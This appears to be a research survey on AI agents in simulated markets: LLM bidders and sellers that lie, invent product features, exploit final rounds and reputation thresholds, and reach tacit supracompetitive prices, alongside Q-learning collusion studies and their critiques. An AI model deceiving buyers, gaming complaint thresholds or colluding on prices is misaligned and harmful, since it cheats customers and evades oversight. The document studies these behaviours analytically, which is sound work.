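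The test didn't measure whether the false claims persuaded people. GPT-4o flagged only 2.60% of this model's pitches. Even if every flagged pitch had won all its comparisons instead of half, the win rate would have risen by just 1.3 percentage points. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of misrepresentation, most of the gain came from something else, perhaps livelier writing. Some of the misrepresentation may then have been a correlated trait that spread because it accompanied a persuasive style.

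In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training on choices, the pitch praised "high-quality materials", and after training on comments as well, it described "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description never mentioned. Vivid detail may help sell a product, and a model that lacks the real details can invent them.

A later study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), likewise reports that reinforcement learning for persuasion alone can produce misaligned behaviour that nobody asked for.

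### Bidders that rewrote their own strategy

Lying played a larger part in the contract market in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 50 scenarios, two language-model bidders compete for a job, and each knows its own real costs, skills and delivery time. In one scenario, a client needs an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both the budget and the deadline.

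GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, who compared their statements with the facts. One of the bidders could adapt. After a session of five rounds, it reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its own instructions, once. These are the results for the six models when the instructions didn't mention deception:

| Model | Win rate | Sessions with a falsehood | Deception density |
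|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 → 0.36 | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.36 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.08 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.40 → 0.60 |

After the revision, every model won more often and had a higher *deception density*, the share of a bidder's turns that contain a falsehood.

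However, the starting figures match those from a separate test in which each bidder sent only one message, and Ying and colleagues don't explain two puzzling results in that test. With one message each, the share of sessions with a falsehood and the share of turns with a falsehood must be the same, yet GPT-5 has 0.94 for one and 0.64 for the other. Bidders in both positions also won at most 12% of the time, although the client was told to pick one of the two. When bidders without any revision debated over several turns, GPT-5 won 16% to 18% of its contests, so part of its apparent improvement may come from a change of format.

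More lying didn't always help, either. In debates against Qwen, Kimi's deception density rose from 0.36 when the instructions didn't mention deception to 0.62 when they allowed it, but its win rate fell from 80% to 66%.

A further experiment steered the revision by advising some bidders to compete honestly and encouraging others to deceive, while a neutral group received no steering. It covered only three models and ten scenarios, all with deception allowed. Gemini won every contest after the honest advice, and Kimi won 90% after the encouragement to deceive. But even after the honest advice, Gemini and Kimi lied in about 40% of their turns and made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with fewer than four in the neutral group. By Ying and colleagues' own definition, this count measures falsehoods, though they interpret the increase as a sign that honesty requires more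 rhetorical effort.

"Evolving Economic Agents on Market Profit: Adaptation, Reward Hacking and Collusion" also tests strategies developed in one scenario on nine others. With encouragement to deceive, Gemini and Qwen won in all nine. With honest advice, Qwen's win rate was 0.67, which would be six of nine. If Qwen's two strategies were equally good and lost three contests between them, all three losses would fall on the honest-advice side about 10% of the time. The difference could be real, but it is weak evidence that deception transfers better to new situations.

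In the neutral group, the bidders often wrote in their reflections that they planned to deceive. Gemini explicitly chose to do so in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%, so a monitor that read the reflections would have caught much of the lying. The reflections were less reliable after the bidders were encouraged to deceive, when Gemini and Qwen failed to recognise about three in ten of their own deceptions.

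### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues claim that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy, a term that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once almost everyone in a population uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Let E(S, T) be the payoff of strategy S against strategy T. Then S is stable if, for every alternative T, either

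E(S, S) > E(T, S)

or

E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

In the first case, newcomers do worse against the majority than the majority does against itself. In the second, they do equally well against the majority but worse when they meet one another.

To apply this to bidding, let a contract be worth 1 to the winner. Two bidders of the same type each win half the time, and a liar always beats an honest bidder. A liar who wins later loses an amount c, for example because the client discovers the lie and demands money back. The payoffs to the bidder in each row are:

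| | Against an honest bidder | Against a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Honest bidder | 1/2 | 0 |
| Liar | 1 − c | (1 − c)/2 |

If lying costs nothing, only lying is stable. If the cost of lying, c, is greater than 1, only honesty is stable. If c is between 1/2 and 1, both are stable, and the starting population determines which one takes over. At c = 0.75, for example, liars earn more than honest bidders only if they make up more than two thirds of the population.

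In the experiment, c was zero, because each session ended when the client chose a winner. Lying could well be stable under such rules, but the experiment didn't test this, because it had no population in which a strategy could spread and only one bidder in each pair adapted. The new instructions replaced the old ones regardless of how much the new ones earned, so the revision was a guided mutation without selection. There was also only one revision, so the results can't be used to predict where repeated revisions would lead. Testing stability would mean starting with a population in which nearly all bidders lie, adding a few honest ones and seeing whether honesty spreads.

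The models already lied in at least 84% of sessions before they adapted, so deception did not emerge during the experiment. The starting rate matters when lying and honesty are both stable. At c = 0.75, a population that starts with 84% liars would move further towards lying, while a mostly honest one would become more honest.

GPT-4o served as both client and auditor, but in 50 sessions human experts agreed with 96% of the client's choices and largely agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive. A bigger limitation is that the client had instructions to check whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, and it never found out whether the winner kept the promise. The experiment does suggest that models already inclined to lie get better at winning such contests when they can learn from a loss, and that they lie in more of their turns as they do so.

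### When the truth comes out later

Reputation penalizes lying only if the loop measures profit over enough rounds. Suppose, using the profits from Lei and colleagues' market, that a dishonest seller earns $6 a round and an honest seller earns $4. If bad ratings drive buyers away from the dishonest seller after four rounds, it has made $24 in total. The honest seller needs six rounds to match that, so a loop that compares them any sooner copies the dishonest one.

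The sellers in that market, all based on GPT-4o, took advantage of such gaps. When asked about their plans, all of them said they intended to exploit the final rounds, after which a bad rating couldn't hurt them. With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales per run involved low-quality goods sold as high-quality.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. If a buyer challenged the claim and it proved false, the buyer received the deposit minus a $1 fee. A seller who lies expects to earn 6 − 8q dollars when buyers challenge with probability q, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale if q exceeds one quarter. Deceptive sales fell to 14 out of about 462, and both sellers and buyers were better off. However, each condition had only five runs, and the benefit depended on circumstances. When messages about a price war put sellers under pressure, the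 number of deceptive sales was 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without.

Repeat purchases help buyers less when they can't judge a service even after receiving it, as with many repairs and medical treatments. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with GPT-5.1 as both experts and customers. Experts could sell a cheap treatment that solved only small problems and charge the price of an expensive one. Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and nearly all customers came to buy, but experts who weren't instructed to care about others kept cheating. The customers focused on prices and largely ignored the experts' incentives.

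Letting customers recognise individual experts raised customers' total income from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated goal, but reduced it from $160 to $55 when the experts were instructed to maximise their own payoff. The $55 was about half of what the customers would have earned by staying out of the market. Forcing experts to charge for the treatment they actually gave brought little improvement. In single-round markets, a rule that made experts solve the customer's problem ended under-treatment and brought every customer into the market, although many experts still overcharged.

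Being able to check claims also doesn't protect buyers if nobody checks them. In a trading simulation in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), an automated classifier marked 12.6% of 2,583 emails between agents as misaligned. Most of these contained false factual claims, which persisted even though the agents could have verified them. The share of emails marked as misaligned fell as the runs went on.

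A platform that can't check claims itself may still learn from complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace where language-model merchants invented most of the features they added to their listings, despite instructions to be honest. Language models acting as buyers preferred a listing with a single invented feature at least 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues lowered a merchant's reputation, and so its sales, whenever its complaint rate exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold above the rate of mistaken complaints that honest sellers receive, so honest sellers lost no business.

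The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They invented much less when each fall in their score also came with a note telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. An evolutionary loop might not need the note, since merchants with lower sales are already copied less.

But a loop might also find out how much lying the threshold allows. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, 30% of misled buyers complain, and the penalty starts at a complaint rate of 7.5%. A merchant that misleads a share f of its buyers gets a complaint rate of

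0.30f + 0.05(1 − f)

which reaches 7.5% at f = 0.1. It can therefore mislead one buyer in ten without any penalty. When Yang and colleagues told language models to stay just under the threshold, the models invented far too much and lost their reputation. Selection could come much closer to the limit, because merchants that go too far leave fewer copies.

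## What collusion is, and when evolved strategies reach it

Sellers can also take more from buyers without misleading anyone if they all keep their prices high. High profits alone don't show that sellers are colluding, because high prices can have several causes and because economists and lawyers define collusion differently.

For economists, collusion requires something that stops each firm from undercutting the others. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses Joseph Harrington's definition, under which collusion involves "a reward-punishment scheme" that makes it worthwhile to price above the competitive level. Each firm keeps its price high because a cut would lead its rivals to cut theirs. The firms need not have communicated to meet this definition.

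Competition law is mainly concerned with whether firms agreed or otherwise coordinated. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues write in *By Fair Means or Foul* that without such coordination, a high price is generally legally neutral under German and European law.

In *explicit collusion*, firms use communication or an agreement to set supracompetitive prices (prices above the Nash level). In *tacit collusion*, only the firms' responses to one another keep prices that high. The agents in this section can't send messages, so any collusion among them is tacit.

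Competing firms can raise their prices at the same time and by the same amount, which can look like collusion. In the two-firm Cournot market, suppose each firm's cost of making a unit rises by 12. The margin becomes 108 minus total output, each firm cuts its Nash output from 40 to 36, and the price rises by 8.

Firms may also charge high prices because they haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. Suppose the two firms happen to change their outputs at the same times and by the same amounts, and each estimates demand without allowing for its rival. Each firm sees the margin fall by 2 for every unit it adds, although its own unit causes only half of that fall. It therefore maximises q(120 − 2q) and produces 30 units, its share of the monopoly quantity, without any threat of punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that firms'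 prices can become correlated in this way even if the firms experiment independently.

Buyers pay the same whether the high price comes from genuine collusion or from a mistake. But a firm that produces 30 units by mistake could immediately earn more by producing more, so better software would end the high price. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon discard algorithms that perform so badly. Genuine collusion, however, might become more stable with better software.

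### When punishment is enough

At the monopoly outcome in the two-firm market, each firm produces 30 units and earns 1,800. If firm 2 keeps producing 30, firm 1's best output is (120 − 30)/2 = 45. Its margin per unit is then also 45, so it earns 2,025, a gain of 225.

Suppose firm 2 responds by producing the Nash quantity of 40 in every later period. Firm 1 can then do no better than produce 40 too, and it earns 1,600 per period, 200 less than before it deviated. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next-period profit relative to current profit. Profit two periods ahead has weight δ², and so on. Deviating doesn't pay if

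225 ≤ 200 · (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 200 · δ/(1 − δ)

This holds if δ is at least 225/425, or about 0.53. The threat is credible because 40 units each is the Nash outcome.

An evolving variant doesn't need to weigh future profit, because the loop counts its profit over several rounds. A variant that deviates in the first round and then earns 1,600 per round has earned 3,625 after two rounds, more than a steady colluder's 3,600. After three rounds it has earned 5,225, less than the colluder's 5,400.

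Punishment can protect the high price only if the loop compares a firm's profit with profits in other markets or with the firm's own earlier profit, as well as with its rival's. In the round when firm 1 deviates, it earns 2,025 and firm 2 earns 1,350. Afterwards they earn the same, so a loop that compares only these two firms will copy the deviator however long the punishment lasts.

For example, consider a large population of firms that meet in random pairs for ten rounds. Some are retaliators, which start at 30 units and switch permanently to 40 once a rival has produced more than 30. The others always produce 40. The row firm's total profit is:

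| | Against a retaliator | Against a firm that always produces 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 18,000 | 15,900 |
| Always produces 40 | 16,400 | 16,000 |

Retaliators earn more on average once they make up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. Below that share they die out, so collusion needs a small group of retaliators to get started. Collusion is also vulnerable in the tenth and last round, when a retaliator that switched to 45 units would gain 225 and escape punishment. Selection could then favour earlier and earlier deviations unless the number of rounds varied unpredictably.

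Economists often measure high profits by the *profit gain*, the share of the distance from Nash to monopoly profit that firms capture:

profit gain = (actual profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

If each firm earns 1,750, the profit gain is (1,750 − 1,600)/(1,800 − 1,600) = 0.75. The firms that misread demand would have a profit gain of 1, so a high value does not prove collusion.

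### Strategies that evolved to collude

In 1987 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to evolve cooperative strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy was a string of 70 bits, 64 of which specified a move for every possible history of the last three rounds. Against a fixed set of opponents, most runs produced strategies that resembled tit-for-tat, the winner of an earlier tournament of computer programs. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. When the strategies evolved against one another, cooperation first declined and then recovered as strategies that reciprocated cooperation spread.

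Firms choose among many outputs, not just two moves. Dixon, Wallis and Moss (2002), in *Axelrod Meets Cournot*, studied a two-firm market with no costs and a price of 1 minus total output. Each firm followed a rule of the form

output = h₀ + h₁ · (rival's previous output)

They first ran a tournament in which each of 1,176 rules played every other. The winner, with h₀ = 0.48 and h₁ = −0.41, came close to maximising its own profit against whatever its rival had just produced. A rule that nearly copied its rival, with h₀ = 0.04 and h₁ = 0.846, earned just over half as much, because it also copied rivals that produced far too much.

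They then let the rules evolve. A rule became more common if it earned more than the population average and less common if it earned less. The near-copier took over the entire population. When two firms both use it, each settles at 0.26 units, close to the monopoly quantity of 0.25. If a rival produces more to try to raise its profit, the near-copier produces more too. Once the near-copier has adjusted, the rival's profit from an output x is x(0.96 − 1.846x), which is highest at x = 0.26.

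Vega-Redondo's imitators copy a quantity only if it earned the most, and they drive the price down to cost. The near-copier follows its rival regardless of how much the rival earns, which makes expanding output unprofitable.

Collusion survived only at low rates of mutation. In the noisy versions, a fixed share of firms switched to randomly chosen rules in every iteration. The Nash profit in this market is 1/9 per firm and the monopoly profit is 1/8, which gives these profit gains:

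| Firms switching to a random rule | Profit of the most common rules | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1248 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1232 | 0.87 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1177 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1099 | −0.09 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0744 | −2.64 |

At a mutation rate of 1 in 1,000, the population cycled among three rules that earned almost the same on average. At higher rates, so many odd rules remained that the population resembled the original tournament, which favours rules close to profit maximisation. Mutations that changed a rule only slightly would probably disrupt collusion less than these random replacements did.

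The scoring also favoured collusion. For most pairs of rules, Dixon and colleagues counted only the profit at the outputs where the two rules settled. Any profit a firm gained in the first few periods after deviating therefore didn't add to its score, as if δ were close to 1.

People behaved similarly when they chose among six rules of this kind. *Learning to collude* (Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma, 2006) reports ten sessions with nine or ten participants each, who learned their own profit and the average profit every day. Average profit would be 576 per day in the Cournot equilibrium and 648 under collusion. In eight sessions, average profit over the last ten days was at least 600, and the highest was 641.

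Firms can collude without reaching a stable equilibrium. *Modeling Implicit Collusion Using Coevolution* (Anderson and Cau, 2009) models two electricity generators that bid supply functions, which state how much each would supply at every price. Each generator used a genetic algorithm to evolve bids based on the last period's price and demand and a forecast of the next period's demand. The generators learned to collude with very little information, in some cases without reaching such an equilibrium. An investigator who looked only for steady high prices might miss this collusion.

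Other evolved markets stayed more competitive. Chen and Ni (1999), in *Using Genetic Algorithms to Simulate the Evolution of an Oligopoly Game*, let market shares change over time and found that collusive pricing did not dominate, even with only three firms. So selection on profit doesn't always lead to collusion. Dixon and colleagues' market had two firms, simple rules that responded to rivals, and comparisons across the whole population, all of which helped collusion emerge.

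### Q-learning and the price-cut test

Since 2020, much of the debate about algorithmic collusion has concerned Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which each firm learns from its own experience instead of copying others. The firm keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from taking action a in situation s. After each period it updates one entry:

Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

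Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α determines how quickly new experience replaces old.

In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, firms sold similar but not identical products and set their prices simultaneously. An action was one of 15 prices and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, which makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The firms tried random prices often at first and almost never by the end. Over 1,000 sessions with two firms, the average profit gain was 0.85.

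To find out why neither firm undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for one period. The other firm cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first firm's discounted profit in over 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%.

The high prices also depended on the conditions that make punishment possible. Firms with no memory of past prices had only modest profit gains. When Calvano and colleagues reduced δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16, and the limited choice of prices could account for up to 0.12 of that. They concluded that the algorithms had learned genuine tacit collusion.

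Memory doesn't always have this effect. Calvano and colleagues note that in an earlier Cournot experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, Q-learning firms restricted output more when they had no memory and didn't care about the future. Those firms could not have been colluding in the economic sense, so at least some of the high prices in this literature must come from poor learning.

### Objections to the Q-learning result

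One criticism of the standard experiments is that both firms use the same learning rate and the same schedule for reducing random choices. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, varied such settings between firms and found it difficult to reach outcomes where every firm earned supracompetitive profits. Differences in cost seem to matter less. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 0.71 when one firm's unit cost was a quarter of the other's.

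The learning is also slow. At typical settings, sessions took about 850,000 periods to settle, which would be about eight years if firms changed prices every five minutes. Firms could train their algorithms in a simulation first, but the algorithms might then face unfamiliar competitors. When Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms that had trained with different partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

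Algorithms that learn faster weaken this objection. Ordinary Q-learning updates one table entry at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses an algorithm that also updates its estimates for nearby prices and experiments more where its estimates are uncertain. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that such methods can reach supracompetitive prices after much less training.

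A more fundamental objection is that the firms may keep prices high because they have explored too little to find a profitable way to undercut. As random choices become rare, the two firms mostly visit a few combinations of prices, and the rest of their tables stay inaccurate. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) tested this by training 1,024 pairs of firms in Calvano's market and then turning learning off.

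Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But in Calvano's test, the firm that cuts its price then returns to its learned strategy, which may lead it to cut prices further. When they instead calculated the best sequence of prices against each trained rival, discounted profit rose by 17.5% on average. Only one pair had no profitable deviation for either firm.

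Several further tests suggest that the price cuts after a deviation aren't a targeted punishment:

- When one firm raised its price to the monopoly level, its rival usually cut its price, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same pattern.
- In 89% of pairs, prices ended up in the same place or cycle from any of the 225 starting situations. A return to high prices after a cut is then inevitable, whatever caused the cut. Even pairs with random tables returned to their old prices 70% of the time, though they took almost three times as long.
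- The trained firms also met a programmed rival that would keep its price high until someone undercut it and then charge the Nash price for ever. Within four periods, 77% of them had undercut it.
- When firms from different pairs met with learning turned off, the price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from Nash to monopoly.

The table could have represented a punishment strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such strategies by hand and stored them in a table of the same size, but the algorithms didn't learn them.

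These results conflict with Calvano and colleagues' report that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game and that firms gave up only 0.2% of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to Calvano's check, which they read as testing a change to one step rather than to an entire plan. Their training also differed from Calvano's in that it stopped after 2 million periods and restarted from random prices every 10,000. When they trained five pairs without restarts until the strategies were stable, as Calvano had, the best deviation still gained 10.4%. This is less than the original 17.5%, which suggests that the difference in training explains some of the original gain, although five pairs is a small sample.

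John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had already made a similar criticism. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argued that it applied to algorithms that explore mechanically, and that algorithms that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. The new results concern random exploration, so that reply doesn't answer them.

The new results also don't rule out that more advanced algorithms can learn to punish. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* tested a neural-network seller that, unlike most of the Q-learning firms, responded differently to a rival's price cuts and increases. It lowered its price after a cut and generally raised it after an increase. The current evidence that Q-learning firms reach high prices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that deliberate-looking punishment causes them.

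### Speculators that trade too little

The same two explanations arise in financial markets. Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth 120 more than its current price, each unit they buy raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price. Their profits are then the same as in the two-firm Cournot market. When they compete, each buys 40 units and the price rises by 80, or two thirds of the way to the asset's value. When they collude, each buys 30 units and the price rises by 60, or halfway. Colluding earns them more than competing, and other traders learn less from the price.

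In 2025, Winston Dou and colleagues found this kind of restraint in simulated speculators that used reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the speculators reacted too weakly to their information and made supracompetitive profits without communicating. The market became less liquid and its prices less informative.

Dou and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. One is through threats of punishment, which support collusion only if prices are not too efficient and the speculators' informational advantage is not too large. The other is that all the speculators learn with the same bias and therefore trade too cautiously, which they call "artificial stupidity". This can persist even in efficient markets, where punishment would not work. By the economic definition at the start of this section, such trading isn't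 collusion, though it has the same effect on prices.

*How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) reported newer research by Dou and Itay Goldstein on speculators that could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise. Mizuta's evolved trader had exploited such investors on its own.

### Conditions that favour collusion

Having few firms helps in two ways. In the Cournot market, the minimum δ for collusion with a permanent return to Nash rises with the number of firms N:

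δ ≥ (N + 1)² / ((N + 1)² + 4N)

The table sets this minimum beside the average profit gains from Calvano and colleagues' price-setting market:

| Firms | Minimum δ in the Cournot market | Profit gain with Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The Q-learning firms used a discount factor δ of 0.95, so impatience probably doesn't explain the decline. A larger market is also harder to learn about, because each firm's table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to over 750,000 with four. When three firms had more time to explore, their profit gain rose to about 0.75.

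Punishment requires memory and some way to notice a deviation. If a rival in the two-firm market takes two periods to respond instead of one, a deviator earns 225 for two periods, and the minimum δ rises from 0.53 to 0.73. Visible prices make a quick response easier, but when Schlechtinger and colleagues trained groups of three and five neural-network sellers, hiding rivals' prices did not significantly change the result. Hiding prices may therefore not be enough to bring them down. The experiment doesn't show that the sellers could still punish one another, because it counted any lasting price above the competitive benchmark as collusive.

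Slow turnover gives punishment time to work. If two firms have only a 50% chance of meeting again each period, future profits can have a weight of at most 0.5, which is below the minimum of 0.53. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, random entry and exit hindered collusion more than any other change they tried. Even though a new firm stayed for at least 1,000 periods on average, the profit gain fell below 0.60 and many deviations became profitable.

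Agents with a shared origin coordinate more easily because they are more likely to respond to one another in compatible ways. For this reason, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) excludes pairings of identical or jointly trained strategies when it tests whether algorithms collude. Grondin and colleagues note that firms could have matching algorithms if they use the same pretrained product from an outside supplier.

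Evolution can produce the same match without a common supplier. Dixon and colleagues' near-copier became profitable once it mostly met copies of itself. In the arithmetic market that charged for tokens, a single founder's descendants usually replaced all other lineages within 25 rounds. If agents in a pricing market were as closely related, two of them might coordinate on a high price the first time they met. Q-learning firms from separate training runs mostly failed to do this.

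## Collusion among language-model agents

Language-model sellers can settle on high prices without any evolution. They have already learned from large amounts of text and can set prices after a paragraph of instructions, whereas Q-learning firms start out knowing nothing and need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. If an experimenter evolves language-model sellers and prices end up high, the cause may be the model's training, the instructions or the selection.

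### Two sellers and a paragraph of instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two GPT-4 sellers in the price-setting market that Calvano and colleagues had used to study Q-learning. A unit costs 1 to make, the Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. In each of 300 periods, each seller received the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. It could not send messages, and it was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program.

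Every seller was told to maximise long-run profit, in one of two wordings. The profit wording added that the seller should not "take actions which undermine profitability", while the volume wording added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Each wording had 21 runs, and both led to supracompetitive prices. The profit wording led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to monopoly profits. With the volume wording, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.55. Sellers with the profit wording also answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the difference.

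A later version of the paper adds runs from February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. With the profit wording, the model's average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

Fish and colleagues define "algorithmic collusion" as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms reach without human design. This definition doesn't require punishment, but they still looked for it by resetting finished runs to an early period, erasing a seller's notes and inserting a sentence about avoiding price wars. Over 3,024 trials, the seller's next price averaged 0.039 higher than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. What the sellers wrote about price wars therefore affected their prices, though the effect is small compared with a monopoly markup of 0.93.

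Fish and colleagues also estimated how the sellers reacted to each other over the last 200 periods. With the profit wording, a seller whose rival had charged 0.10 less lowered its own price by about 0.01 in the next period, and roughly half of any change carried over to the period after. They consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but such a mild response would hardly deter a seller from cutting its price. If both sellers charge 1.93 and one cuts its price to 1.83 for a single period, its profit rises from 33.7 to 38.1. The estimated response would then cost it only about 1.0 in total over all later periods. Sellers may react more strongly to a sudden large cut than to the ordinary fluctuations in the data, but testing this would require forcing such cuts.

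In a further experiment, sellers with the volume wording were instructed to prefer early profits to later ones. Impatience should make punishment less of a threat, and it did lower the profits of Q-learning firms. But the language-model sellers' average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and they wrote about price wars more often. Either the instruction didn't make them impatient or their prices never depended on weighing future losses.

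Fish and colleagues also paired a seller given the profit wording with one given the volume wording. The seller with the volume wording charged less and earned more. But two sellers with the profit wording earned more combined than two with the volume wording, so a loop that copied the higher earner in each market would spread the volume wording and lower the sellers' combined profit.

### Four sellers from different companies

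In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) kept the instruction fixed and varied the model. The market had four firms, which lowers the Nash price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. The sellers were the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Their prompt was a shortened version of the profit wording, and they saw the last 20 periods.

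Lee tested eleven compositions: four with a single model, six with two firms for each of two models, and one with all four models. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 periods. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

| Models in the market | Profit gain | Price | Settled runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
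| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The profit gain can mislead, as it does in the GPT markets, where the average is below zero even though the sellers weren't competing. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many buyers bought nothing.

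In four Gemini runs, the price similarly stayed at 3.00 from the first period on. Each firm earned about 0.034 per period. A firm that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned 0.49, about fourteen times as much, if the others stayed at 3.00. In their notes, the sellers described keeping the price at 3.00 as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Gemini firms opened at a price of 3.00 and Claude firms at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then usually fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped changing them. From then on, Gemini firms newly undercut by a rival lowered their own price in the next period 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude, 30% for GPT and 31% for DeepSeek. Gemini and Claude, which had the most profitable single-model markets, were the least likely to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own price.

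Undercutting would have raised a firm's profit, at least at first: if three firms charge the monopoly price and the fourth charges 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. The high prices seem to have lasted mainly because the firms stopped trying other prices, which critics also suspect of Q-learning firms. However, Lee's figures come from undercuts that happened during play, and the other firms might have responded differently to a forced price cut.

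What the sellers wrote is a poor guide to how they priced. Fish and colleagues found that writing about price wars made GPT-4 charge more. In Lee's markets, however, DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53% of its notes and Claude in 4%, yet DeepSeek's markets were far more competitive.

Mixing models didn't reliably reduce profits. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. Lee argues that the effect depends on which models are mixed, and that Gemini pulls prices up because it opens high and stops high. The market with Gemini and DeepSeek fits this, with a profit gain of 0.73 against an average of 0.48 in the two models' single-model markets. But on Lee's main test, none of the seven mixtures differs significantly from its single-model markets after correction for multiple tests. The effect of mixing Gemini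 with GPT changed sign between the two days of data collection. The best evidence that mixing affects profits comes from the market with all four models, which was less profitable than the single-model average on both days.

### The model that raises the price earns less

The two models in a mixed market didn't share the profits equally:

| Pair | Earned more (price, profit gain) | Earned less (price, profit gain) |
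|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | Claude (2.07, 0.95) | Gemini (2.09, 0.88) |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | DeepSeek (1.79, 0.87) | Gemini (1.85, 0.59) |
| Claude and DeepSeek | DeepSeek (1.53, 0.39) | Claude (1.59, 0.27) |
| Gemini and GPT | Gemini (2.05, 0.52) | GPT (2.07, 0.17) |
| Claude and GPT | Claude (1.50, 0.25) | GPT (1.60, −0.32) |
| GPT and DeepSeek | DeepSeek (1.47, 0.26) | GPT (1.63, −0.48) |

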